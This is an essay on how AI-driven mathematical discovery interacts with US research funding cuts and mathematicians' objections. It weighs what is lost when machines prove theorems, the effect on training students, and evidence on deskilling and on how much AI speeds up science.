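Meanwhile, the administration was finding money for AI. In November 2025 it announced the Genesis Mission, initially without a set budget, to promote American dominance in AI and its use in science. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that Kratsios acknowledged total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion would pay for research awards, specialised datasets and facilities. NSF's own plans for the mission include laboratories that run experiments automatically and very large datasets for training AI.

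In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched Exponentiating Mathematics, a programme that aims to speed up pure mathematics by building an AI "co-author" that can break a hard problem into smaller results and prove them. NSF also funds an institute at Carnegie Mellon University to help mathematicians use computer reasoning.

Private investors can move faster than public funders. Harmonic, a start-up that wants to build a mathematical superintelligence, has raised more than $250 million. That is close to the $273 million the president proposed for a year of NSF research in mathematics and all the physical sciences combined, although Harmonic's money is a one-off sum that has to cover more than a year.

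The 2027 budget request would also cut NSF's spending on AI by 32%, from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million. Because almost everything else would shrink faster, AI's share of the agency's budget would rise from about 11% to about 17%. A mathematician could reasonably conclude that the government prefers AI to mathematics, even though AI researchers at universities could also lose grants.

### Do researchers blame AI for the cuts?

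Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who helped to draft the Leiden Declaration, comes close to linking research funding and AI. In an essay for Boston Review, he writes that cuts to graduate programmes cost American universities 200 doctoral places in mathematics in one year. He calculates that the total market value of the companies working on AI for mathematics would pay for 200 places a year for 500 years.

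The loss is substantial, since American universities award only about 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics. But a company cannot spend its market value, and Harris does not claim that AI companies caused the cuts. The comparison expresses resentment that investors have so much money for machine mathematics when universities cannot afford students. A shorter column, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), explains the reasons for the declaration without mentioning cuts.

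Tao is a better test, because he lost funding in 2025 and criticised AI companies in 2026. In his essay on the cuts, he blames the administration, accuses it of seeing independent science as a threat to its power, and never mentions AI. The medallists' declaration, a year later, was about how companies treat mathematics. Losing a grant may have made Tao more sensitive to threats to his field, but he gave different reasons for the two complaints and addressed the complaints to different people.

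Mathematicians outside the United States also distrust the AI industry, and American science funding cuts can't explain the view of Peter Scholze, who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Germany. He endorsed the Leiden Declaration and said that he thinks about mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text where he can, according to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

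The evidence shows that some researchers associate AI's wealth with their own losses, but not that the losses caused their distrust. Showing that would require comparing mathematicians who lost grants with similar ones who did not, preferably using opinions from before and after the cuts. The UCLA suspension would be a good case to study, because the government chose the university for reasons unrelated to anyone's research.

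### Could cheap proofs put an end to grants?

Researchers might also fear that once a machine can prove theorems cheaply, nobody will fund people to do it. OpenAI spent about $2,000 on computing to obtain ten results, including the nonsofic group, while the average NSF research grant in 2025 paid about $192,000 a year for three years.

There is some sign of this worry among mathematicians. A commenter on the mathematician David Bessis's newsletter, apparently also a mathematician, wrote that mathematicians are the people who most need convincing that mathematics will still be useful. This is only one person's impression of colleagues.

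So far, AI results do not appear to have influenced the budgets. Trump proposed halving NSF in 2025 and again on 3 April 2026, the month before OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The House offered the same $7 billion in both years. The Senate committee published its draft two months after the Navier–Stokes announcement and proposed giving NSF slightly more, even though anyone who believed that machines had made mathematicians redundant had plenty of results to cite by then. However, budgeting is slow, and most of the largest results came too late to affect this budget.

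A more immediate danger is that funders will keep paying people but expect them to work on AI. The Leiden document warned that incentives to use AI for its own sake were already distorting hiring and funding. NSF's 2027 plans for mathematics and the physical sciences partly support this warning. Their first priority is AI for science and the science of AI, followed by quantum technology and the foundations of biotechnology. With only 7% of applications likely to succeed, a mathematician would have good reason to mention AI in a proposal. If enough researchers do so reluctantly, resentment of AI could grow even among those who keep their funding. The incentive is documented and this reaction is plausible, but the documents do not show how researchers feel about the incentive.

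### Dependence on company computing

Mathematicians used to need little more than a library and time to think. By Aaronson's estimate, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost at least about $15 million, enough to fund 26 average NSF research grants in full. No ordinary grant would cover such an attempt, so a university group that wants to work at that scale must get help from a company or wait for the price to fall.

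The government does pay for some alternatives. NSF is building a large shared computing facility in Texas, partly to give researchers across the country access to AI resources. It expects the facility to be ready in the 2027 fiscal year and to cost about $40 million a year to run. In August 2025, NSF awarded $75 million to the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence for open AI models and related tools. These are large sums for mathematics, but researchers in every field will share the Texas facility.

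Of the links between funding and attitudes, dependence on companies has the clearest effects, though they differ. Buckmaster's reliance on an OpenAI product led to open suspicion. Tao supported the Royal Society letter, but his past work with the industry kept his name off it. Counting only critical statements would therefore miss some of the effect, because close ties can keep critics quiet as well as make them angry.

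It is less clear how much the cuts added to this dependence. Even the largest NSF budget in recent years would not have paid for frontier models at every university, and companies were ahead in computing long before 2025. But cuts weaken a researcher's position when a company offers free access, and they shrink or delay the public alternatives. Someone who dislikes dependence on companies has a strong reason to want more public computing but a weaker one to want slower AI, because a slowdown would leave researchers dependent on whichever companies owned the existing models.

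### Why would taxpayers pay for understanding?

Public attitudes could also change once machines can produce scientific results, because people who support science for those results may see no reason to keep paying scientists. In a June online discussion, *Mathematicians issue warning as AI rapidly gains ground* (pseudolus, 2026), one commenter loved science funding, "but not because it's a jobs program for nerds". Another replied that advancing human understanding is the most important part of mathematics. These two anonymous comments show that both views exist, but not how common either is.

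In 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 88% of Democrats but only 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. In 2025, about half of each party's supporters told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. If the public judged AI mainly through the dispute over science funding, the parties would probably disagree about AI too. But Pew conducted both surveys before the results of 2026, and neither tested whether people would still pay mathematicians whose theorems a machine could prove.

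Scientists themselves encouraged the public to judge research by its results. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, made the classic case for government funding in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report to President Truman in 1945. Bush argued that basic research, done without a practical aim, produces a general understanding of nature that eventually leads to new medicines, industries and weapons. He thought companies under commercial pressure would not do enough of this research, so the government should pay for it. Congress founded NSF five years later to promote the progress of science, advance "the national health, prosperity, and welfare" and secure the national defence.

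Tao makes the same kind of argument in his 2025 essay. He writes that research at IPAM helped make some MRI scans up to ten times faster, and that past basic science made weather forecasts, satellite navigation and secure online payments possible. He calculates that NSF's whole budget for mathematics and the physical sciences costs each citizen about five dollars a year.

Bush argued that grants lead to understanding, which leads to useful results. Researchers could promise results to the government and pursue understanding for its own sake, because the same work produced both. Harris found the word "understand" in the summaries of nine out of ten of his department's NSF proposals that year. In remarks at an IPAM workshop in September 2026, quoted in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026), Tao said that until very recently people could answer a hard question only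 by understanding it, but that now they can get the answer without the understanding. A government that funded mathematics to get the faster scan could in future buy the algorithm from a company, and the patient would be no worse off.

Mathematicians can reply in three ways. They can argue that understanding is still useful, since someone must decide which questions are worth asking and recognise where an answer applies. This reply keeps Bush's argument intact, but it would be weaker if AI became good at those things too. They can point to teaching, as Tasmin does. Or they can ask the public to value understanding for itself, as it values music or history. Governments pay for those, but much less than for science. The spending bills that gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026 gave the national endowments for the arts and the humanities sums in the low hundreds of millions.

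Mathematicians have so far rarely had to make this case because of peer review. The commenter on Bessis's newsletter noted that mathematicians themselves largely decide who gets the government's research money. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would let political appointees choose which proposals to fund, and thousands of scientists have objected. If the rule takes effect, mathematicians will have to persuade people who may care only about the answer.

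A fall in research funding doesn't prove that the work has lost its value. Saunders argues that if human experts are still valuable, someone will keep paying for them, and that if they aren't, there is no good reason to hold machines back so that people can go on doing mathematics. The first claim is too optimistic. When everyone benefits a little from a piece of knowledge, no single buyer has much reason to pay for it, which is why Bush wanted the government to fund research. Even a willing government may not be enough. Congress voted NSF its money for 2026, but the agency left more than $1 billion of it unspent.

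### Hypocrisy and misplaced blame

Some defenders of human research might answer the charge of anti-intellectualism by pointing to the people who cut science funding. An official who backs the 2027 request but complains that slower AI would deny people new knowledge is inconsistent, because cutting research grants by almost two-thirds also delays discoveries. The official might reply that AI will make more discoveries per dollar than people do, and Kratsios has defended changes to grant-making by arguing that too few proposals aim for groundbreaking ideas. But the request would also cut NSF's AI research, so it is hard to see as a plan to get more discoveries from the same money.

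This inconsistency would damage the official's credibility, but the charge of anti-intellectualism could still be true. Most critics of slowing AI are also not inconsistent in this way. Saunders makes the same charge and has nothing to do with the budget, and an AI researcher whose grant NSF ended could make it without contradiction. Whether the charge is fair depends on what anti-intellectualism means and on what the restraint would do.

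The opposite accusation is that mathematicians oppose AI because they are angry about the cuts. One test is whether more funding would resolve their complaints. If Congress doubled NSF's budget, Harris's complaint about lost doctoral places would mostly go away, and dependence on companies would ease. The medallists' complaints about the companies and the Royal Society letter's warning about extinction would remain.

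The accusation therefore fits some of the resentment but little of what the main statements ask for. Where it does fit, slowing AI would be a poor remedy, because it would not restore funding to mathematics departments. The British government has also cut mathematics programmes while hoping to excel at AI, according to the Financial Times' *AI doesn’t add up if you neglect the mathematicians*. A government can fund both, and researchers who have lost funding have good reason to take that complaint to the people who set the budget.

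## What is lost if machines make the discoveries?

One worry is that something valuable is lost when a machine finds a result, even if the result is correct and free to read. Doubling the science budget would not address this worry. Some people miss the understanding that used to come with a proof, and others miss the chance to achieve something. Many worry that students may have nothing left to practice on, and a few worry about a time when nobody can tell whether the machines are doing good work. These arguments rest on different facts, and slowing AI would help with some much more than others.

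### A theorem without the understanding

Many people in this debate start from the account of mathematics that William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, gave in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He suggested asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and treated proving theorems as only one of the ways they do it. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a very long list of cases. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because mathematicians still didn't know why four colours are enough, and that doubts about whether the theorem was true had little to do with it.

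He also drew on his own career. After other mathematicians abandoned the first area he worked in, he changed his approach. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much of his effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and he left them theorems to prove. He got less credit for individual results, but this time many people entered the field.

Mathematicians award jobs and prizes for proving theorems, which is odd if the goal is understanding. David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) explains why this used to work. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, ranks one theorem as the second best of his career although its proof takes only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem ought to exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He then used one of those definitions to settle a classical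 conjecture, and that result made his reputation. Committees could safely reward him for the conjecture because, as the medallists later said, people could rarely solve one without new ideas. An AI system can solve a conjecture and earn the same recognition without giving mathematicians a concept they can use.

In an early example from 2026, the start-up Math Inc used AI to translate Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing into Lean. Her work shows how tightly equal spheres can fill space in 8 and 24 dimensions. The 200,000 lines of code were correct, but many of the people who build Lean's libraries were angry. A library needs general definitions that other proofs can reuse. Extracting them from a one-off proof is slow work, which the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls canonisation. According to Bessis, the Lean community had been working on Viazovska's theorems for years, and once the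 company had taken the credit for finishing first, nobody had much to gain from cleaning up the code. He expects formal mathematics to split into a library that people understand and a heap of true results whose proofs no human has followed.

In his April essay, Bessis still saw a huge gap between the problems AI could solve and a serious breakthrough, but OpenAI closed it by September. His point about reuse still holds. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 85 times as long as Math Inc's code, which at least translated an argument, Viazovska's, that people already understood.

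Understanding also has practical uses. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how experienced readers judge whether a proof is plausible well before they have checked it. They look for a story that shows which step is crucial, which steps are routine, and how the method might apply to another problem. A single wrong sign can ruin a long calculation, but a reader who understands its strategy can often fix the error.

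Not everyone accepts Thurston's ranking. Gowers declined to sign the medallists' declaration mainly because it treats solving problems as only a means to understanding. He sees a spectrum from people who mostly want to solve problems, and value concepts as tools for that, to people who mostly want the concepts and value problems because they help develop them. He thinks mathematics has benefited from both. Jacob Tsimerman is close to the problem-solving end. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he says that "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win", though he grants that there is truth and beauty in the subject when one steps back.

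Gowers is right that the declaration describes only some mathematicians, but that doesn't make the loss smaller. People who want to understand can study a machine's proof, but it leaves nothing to do for those who wanted to solve the problem themselves. Tsimerman wrote in May that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving and might not want to continue without it.

In a reply to the medallists on Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he expects the standard of understanding to shift, as it has before. One of his examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof fills thousands of pages, and no single person can fully absorb it. This example is only partly reassuring, because somebody understood each part of that proof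 well enough to write it, whereas many of OpenAI's October proofs were not understood by anyone when they arrived.

People may still come to understand the mathematics that machines discover, and AI may help them do it. Matt Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports using AI to understand ideas better, which Baker considers the purpose of research. Daniel Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that even if machines explained everything beautifully, people would still have to learn what the machines had found. Litt expects the resulting explosion of mathematics to need more mathematicians than ever. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, points out that mathematicians who insist on understanding their own work can only go so fast, but guesses that they could still go much faster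 than they do today.

So people might understand much more mathematics than they do now, even if they understood a smaller share of what is known. But there is no longer a guarantee that at least one person understands a difficult theorem when it is proved. Someone has to produce that understanding separately, with little reward. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), presented at a meeting OpenAI held in August, describes a scenario in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics but progress still stalls. Litt does not predict this, but he thinks it could easily happen if universities carry on as they are. If he is right, the remedy is to pay and promote people for explaining things, which universities could do however fast AI progresses.

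### First discoveries and achievement

Tsimerman's complaint is harder to answer, because no explanation from a machine would give him back the win. The philosopher Harvey Lederman raises a similar worry in general terms in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later and was devastated, and nobody can be first there again. Discoveries in mathematics or philosophy are scarce in the same way. If making one is good in itself, and machines make all of them, people permanently lose one kind of good life.

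Lederman raises this argument only to reject it. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved all those people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding, or the solution to a practical problem.

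I think the example shows less than Lederman wants it to.

 

In the penicillin story, the alien who found the drug before Fleming told nobody, so the world still needed Fleming to find it. A mathematician who wants to prove that VP≠VNP today isn't needed in that way, because anyone who wants the answer can download it. The story suggests that being first is unimportant, but it leaves open whether being needed matters. Lederman separately agrees that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that the end of all such work would be a loss, but he expects love, friendship, art and new adventures to make up for it.

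Philosophers who write about achievement don't usually require anyone to be first. Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement is a difficult process by which a person competently produces something, and that much of its value comes from exercising will and reason along the way. Thomas Hurka, in *Games and the Good* (2006), finds value in carrying out a difficult and complex plan even when the goal is as trivial as getting a ball into a hole. On either account, a student who re-proves a hard theorem without looking up the answer has achieved something.

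Hurka builds on Bernard Suits, who in *The Grasshopper* (1978) defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts a rule against doing so because otherwise there would be no game. Suits imagined a Utopia where machines supply everything people need and all scientific questions have been answered. People there could still do science the way people do crosswords, by agreeing not to look at the answers.

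Near the end of Suits's book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which some of the Utopians decide that a life of only games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, then persuade everyone else, and finally outlaw the computers. The story is awkward for anyone who would slow AI so that people are still needed, because the Utopians would have to work for their discoveries again only as a result of their own ban.

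Rediscovery is an effective way to learn. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started with cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had dealt with that case more than 200 years earlier. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and noticed a pattern that holds for every power. He did not prove the theorem, but when teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise.

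Rediscovery seems less likely to sustain a career. Few people would pay a professor to spend three years on a question with a published answer, or read the paper afterwards. Gowers's group at Cambridge has already lost one of its main motivations. The group tries to get computers to prove theorems by first working out how people do it, but language models can now prove interesting theorems without such insights. Gowers still thinks the project is valuable as an intellectual exercise, but it used to be a way to build something nobody had.

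Lederman notes that chess players and athletes manage without being needed. People kept high-jumping after the aeroplane was invented. But Lederman also sympathises with Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, who lost to a Google DeepMind program in 2016 and later retired because he could never again be the best. Lederman was trained to produce knowledge and finds little comfort in the thought of merely acquiring it. He suspects that he and Lee have values that a later culture will rightly revise. If so, much of this loss falls on people who chose their careers before the change, and later generations may not feel it.

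Some mathematicians would lose a sense of taking part in a shared human project, which is distinct from both achievement and play. Baker quotes a colleague, Josephine Yu, for whom reading a paper means marvelling at the human brains behind the ideas, and doing research means joining a conversation that has gone on for thousands of years. For Yu, a machine's theorem is like an album of AI-generated songs released by a favourite band. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, by contrast, Amit Sahai (2026) finds some of AI's new ideas beautiful. But the sense of sharing in a human project is still reasonable to value, and better machine proofs would not restore it.

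Lederman compares his own feelings to grief over the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife grew up. These dialects have separate words for a chestnut when it is boiled, dried or made into porridge. It makes sense to grieve for them, but the young people who leave for better lives don't wish that someone had forced them to stay, and the old people don't want to go back fifty years. Grief shows that something valuable is being lost, but we need a further argument to show that anyone should prevent the loss, especially if other people would have to make sacrifices to prevent it.

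### What beginners learn on

Students have a stronger case than established professors because they need open problems to learn from. Tsimerman spent his first eight months as a doctoral student reading theory and feeling more and more overwhelmed, until he begged his supervisor, Peter Sarnak, for a problem. He solved it, and they wrote it up as his first result. Sarnak then gave him much harder problems. Tsimerman would return months later having got nowhere, and Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another. Sarnak told Quanta Magazine that a student has to fail in order to learn where the difficulties lie and develop an intuition about where the answers are.

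AI threatens the first step of this training most directly. A supervisor looks for a problem that is new, interesting and within a beginner's reach, and a frontier model is likely to solve such a problem in an afternoon. Yu says AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation", and Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he fears they would be preparing for a career that may not exist.

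On the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Terence Tao wrote that AI was mining the good open problems in a non-renewable fashion. There are infinitely many problems, but Tao argues that mathematicians can run short of good ones, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but finding it would probably teach us nothing about anything else. A good problem is hard enough to require a new idea, but close enough to known methods that people learn something from trying to solve it.

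Researchers used to find such problems by knowing what was easy and what was hard in their area. Tao argues that AI has blurred this distinction. Some problems are still too hard for AI, but nobody can tell which ones, partly because the models keep improving and partly because the companies don't publish their failures. Promising problems have therefore become so valuable that even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge effort to solve it first. Like Tasmin, Tao fears that mathematicians will start keeping their ideas secret. *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026) similarly urges senior mathematicians to protect the ideas of students and recent graduates.

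The scarcity is less absolute than the word "non-renewable" suggests. In *Math 2.0*, slides for an October talk, Tao (2026) notes that most frontier problems remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing, and that mathematics can always supply harder ones. Baker has notebooks containing dozens of problems that public models cannot solve. But these problems are still open because they are hard, so they are poorly suited to a second-year student.

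New problems mostly come from thinking about old ones. Baker also quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians pose a problem because working to solve it, and then digesting partial or complete solutions, has tended to push the field forward. If a machine solves a problem too early and gives no account of how it did so, the solution may interrupt this process and leave mathematics worse off. On this view, the supply of good problems can recover if people digest results about as fast as machines produce them, but otherwise it shrinks. Tao's evidence that the supply is shrinking is his own experience and that of his colleagues, and confirming it would take several years of data.

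András Juhász of Oxford draws the opposite lesson in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He also fears for mathematicians' jobs and wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he doesn't want to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Gowers's boyhood attempt on cubes supports this, since a beginner can learn from a problem that someone else has already solved. The obstacle is partly institutional, because a doctoral student normally has to produce a new theorem. A university could decide to award the degree for a new explanation instead. It couldn't so easily recreate the experience of working on a question without knowing whether an answer exists, because a student with a frontier model can use it to get unstuck at any moment.

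### People who can judge and direct

Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to keep human experts. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects human expertise to remain essential for finding promising questions, supplying key ideas and assessing the reliability of what AI produces. This is a central theme of its October report, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, according to Tao (2026).

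In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, describes using AI models in daily work. Idrissi asks one model for an argument, asks two or three others to find the mistake, and then reads the argument critically. The models' objections save time, but their agreement proves little because different models tend to make related errors. The critical reading works only because Idrissi learned to read proofs before the models existed.

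People may not need to do as much of this judging in the future. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten research questions under the name First Proof to test what AI could do. According to Litt, as Bessis reports, the various systems together solved six to eight of them, but OpenAI did not know which of its own solutions were correct. Outside mathematicians had to determine which were. Nine months later, programs certified the Riemann proof and people had only to vet its statement, so it would be rash to assume that people's role in choosing questions is safe. Baker thinks AI will soon be at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive. Litt advises universities not to base their plans on AI's current weaknesses, because the models improve much faster than universities adapt.

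People can be a useful check on machines without being better than them. A patient can sensibly want a second opinion from a slightly worse doctor, as long as that doctor would notice a gross error. Likewise, a society that relies on machine mathematics has reason to keep some people who can follow it, object to it, and explain it to everyone else. This requires a few thousand well-trained mathematicians, but they don't have to make most of the discoveries unless making discoveries is the only way to become well trained.

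Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubts that even the best people will keep up with machines. Sahai remembers fellow undergraduates who could understand the mathematics but gave up on research because they were so much slower than the top students, and expects every mathematician to learn how that feels. Slow understanding may be enough for oversight if many people share the work, which would explain why Sahai thinks we need more mathematicians.

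### What happened to skill in chess, Go and medicine

Chess and Go players have already experienced something like this. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people kept playing. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million member accounts in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive, and a popular pastime is different from a profession, but the continued popularity of chess shows that people can stay interested in an activity after machines surpass them at it.

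Players' skill seems to have benefited too. Gaessler and Piezunka's *Training with AI* (2023) studied the spread of early chess computers, which reached some players before others, and found that they helped people improve by substituting for scarce human training partners. But players who trained this way did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes. Because these computers were much weaker than today's programs, the study is better evidence about practising with a computer than about how people fare once computers outplay them.

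The evidence from Go is closer. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move's chance of winning with that of the move a superhuman program would have chosen. The quality of human decisions rose significantly after superhuman programs arrived in 2016. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves became better. Professionals did not become lazy or imitative after losing to a machine. Other things also changed over those years, but the timing makes the programs the most likely cause of the improvement.

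Go differs from mathematical research in ways that favour the player. Tournaments forbid outside help, so professionals need the skill themselves, whereas a mathematician may use AI throughout a project. Every game starts from an empty board, but a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis can be solved for the first time only once. Players can also run strong programs at home and explore what would have happened after a different move, while OpenAI has not shown outsiders much of how its agents reached their proofs.

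Doctors who use AI during their work may be a better comparison. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors then did some examinations with the system and some without it. In unassisted examinations, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the change (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

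The result is worrying, but the study was observational and something else may have changed. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier. The detection rate in the AI-assisted examinations was 25.3%, which is also lower than the rate before anyone had the system. Unless the AI made doctors worse while using it, this suggests tiredness or a different mix of patients explains part of the decline. I would treat the study as a good reason to check for lost skill, but as weak evidence of how much is lost.

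*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) gives firmer evidence from a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. They did 127% better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared. High-school exercises are very different from research, but the trial and Sarnak's view of failure both suggest that people learn less when they can skip the part where they are stuck. Both versions used the same underlying model, so redesigning the tool prevented most of the harm without weakening the AI.

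### What a slower pace would save

Now that a machine has settled the Riemann hypothesis, no person can ever be the first to do so. Slowing AI would have kept the problem open for longer, but a machine would probably have settled it eventually unless AI stopped improving for good. The delay may still matter a great deal to particular people. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa needed the Navier–Stokes problem to stay open only until they had finished. A delay of 20 years would cover much of the working life of today's young professors, and later students would at least have chosen mathematics knowing what to expect.

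Understanding is easier to recover, because a proof that nobody understands this year will still be there in ten years, perhaps with better machines to explain it. But recovering it requires people who are able and willing to learn, so even a temporary break in training could do lasting damage. Mathematicians learn much of their craft from other mathematicians, through conversations and failed attempts that never reach a journal. If most supervisors followed Tsimerman and took no students for a decade, few people would be left to teach in the decade after that. The written literature would survive, but a literature was not enough to keep people in Thurston's first field.

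Slower AI would give universities more time to prevent such a break, for example by changing what they accept as a doctoral thesis. Andrew Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn, wants to redefine a mathematician as someone who strives to advance human understanding of mathematics, and to change how mathematicians earn credit accordingly (*On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, 2026). A university could start on this now. Extra time would help if universities were trying to change and needed longer, but they would mostly waste it if they spent it defending the old system.

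Pace matters most for Tao's supply of good problems, which depends on how quickly machines solve problems compared with how quickly people absorb the solutions. A modest slowdown might still leave machines far ahead. To protect the supply, machine discovery in a field would have to slow to roughly the speed at which people can absorb it, or people would have to absorb it faster, perhaps with AI's help. Nobody has measured either speed.

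## Does AI make science advance faster, and what would delay cost?

Slowing AI might preserve some research for humans, but it would also delay theorems and cures. Opponents of slowing usually take for granted that this loss would be large. AI has clearly sped up problem-solving in mathematics. The evidence in other sciences is patchier, and much of the best of it concerns specialised systems that a slowdown of frontier AI might not affect.

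### Counting solved problems

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most as solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

The ranking depends on how often papers mention each problem. This is a sensible measure, because mathematicians often mention a conjecture when their own theorem depends on it, and settling the conjecture then affects many other results. But it favours old problems, problems with memorable names, and fields that publish a lot. A deep question that nobody has named would be hard to count.

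AI companies most want to solve famous problems, so 32% is a poor estimate of how much of mathematics AI can handle. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems to get the 372 results it released in October, a success rate of 9%. The company described 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It had earlier announced a 45% success rate, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of problems and the amount of computing used.

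The figure is different for another list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). To produce the ranking, language models from four developers compared pairs of problems and picked the more important one, based on fame, reach across fields and practical effects. Leech and colleagues found 90 of the 500 problems among the October results. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking is not an expert consensus, and using AI to judge the importance of AI's achievements is somewhat circular. Still, 90 problems from one release is a very large number by any earlier standard.

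Counts can also mislead about when a problem was solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems Erdős posed, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier, but nobody had connected the solutions to the list (Quanta Magazine, 2026). This is much less likely to affect the top 100, since mathematicians would rarely overlook a solution to a problem they mention all the time.

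Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, according to djbinder. These figures don't support the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can settle a conjecture without much new theory.

The count doesn't measure whether anyone has gained an idea they can use again, but there are early signs that some people have. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert then extended, and was stunned to find both papers used in OpenAI's solutions to two completely unrelated problems. Besides the two answers, Sauer learned that the method applies much more widely than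 expected. But this is one mathematician's reaction within days of the release, and it will take years to see how many of the 372 results have this effect.

Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's work. The blogger dynomight estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it can do some things in minutes that used to take hours. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* of its former time. When *p* is one third, even instant answers leave two thirds of the former time, so output rises by only 50%. This limit holds only while people keep working in the old way, and dynomight expects them to reorganise their work, as they would reorganise the whole energy system if batteries became a hundred times cheaper.

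### What has reached use in other sciences

Hurricane forecasting is one of AI's clearest successes. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and Google DeepMind's model was among the best at predicting storm paths in the 2025 season. A more accurate forecast helps people decide whether to evacuate, even if nobody understands how the model arrived at it. Forecasters also find out within days whether it was right.

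DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Hassabis calling the achievement "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The figure comes from multiplying about 200 million predicted shapes by the five years or so that a doctoral student might once have spent on one. Nobody would have done a billion years of that work, so the figure is a poor measure of how much faster biology has become. AlphaFold helps mainly because a biologist who needs a particular shape can look up a good prediction instead of starting with a long experiment.

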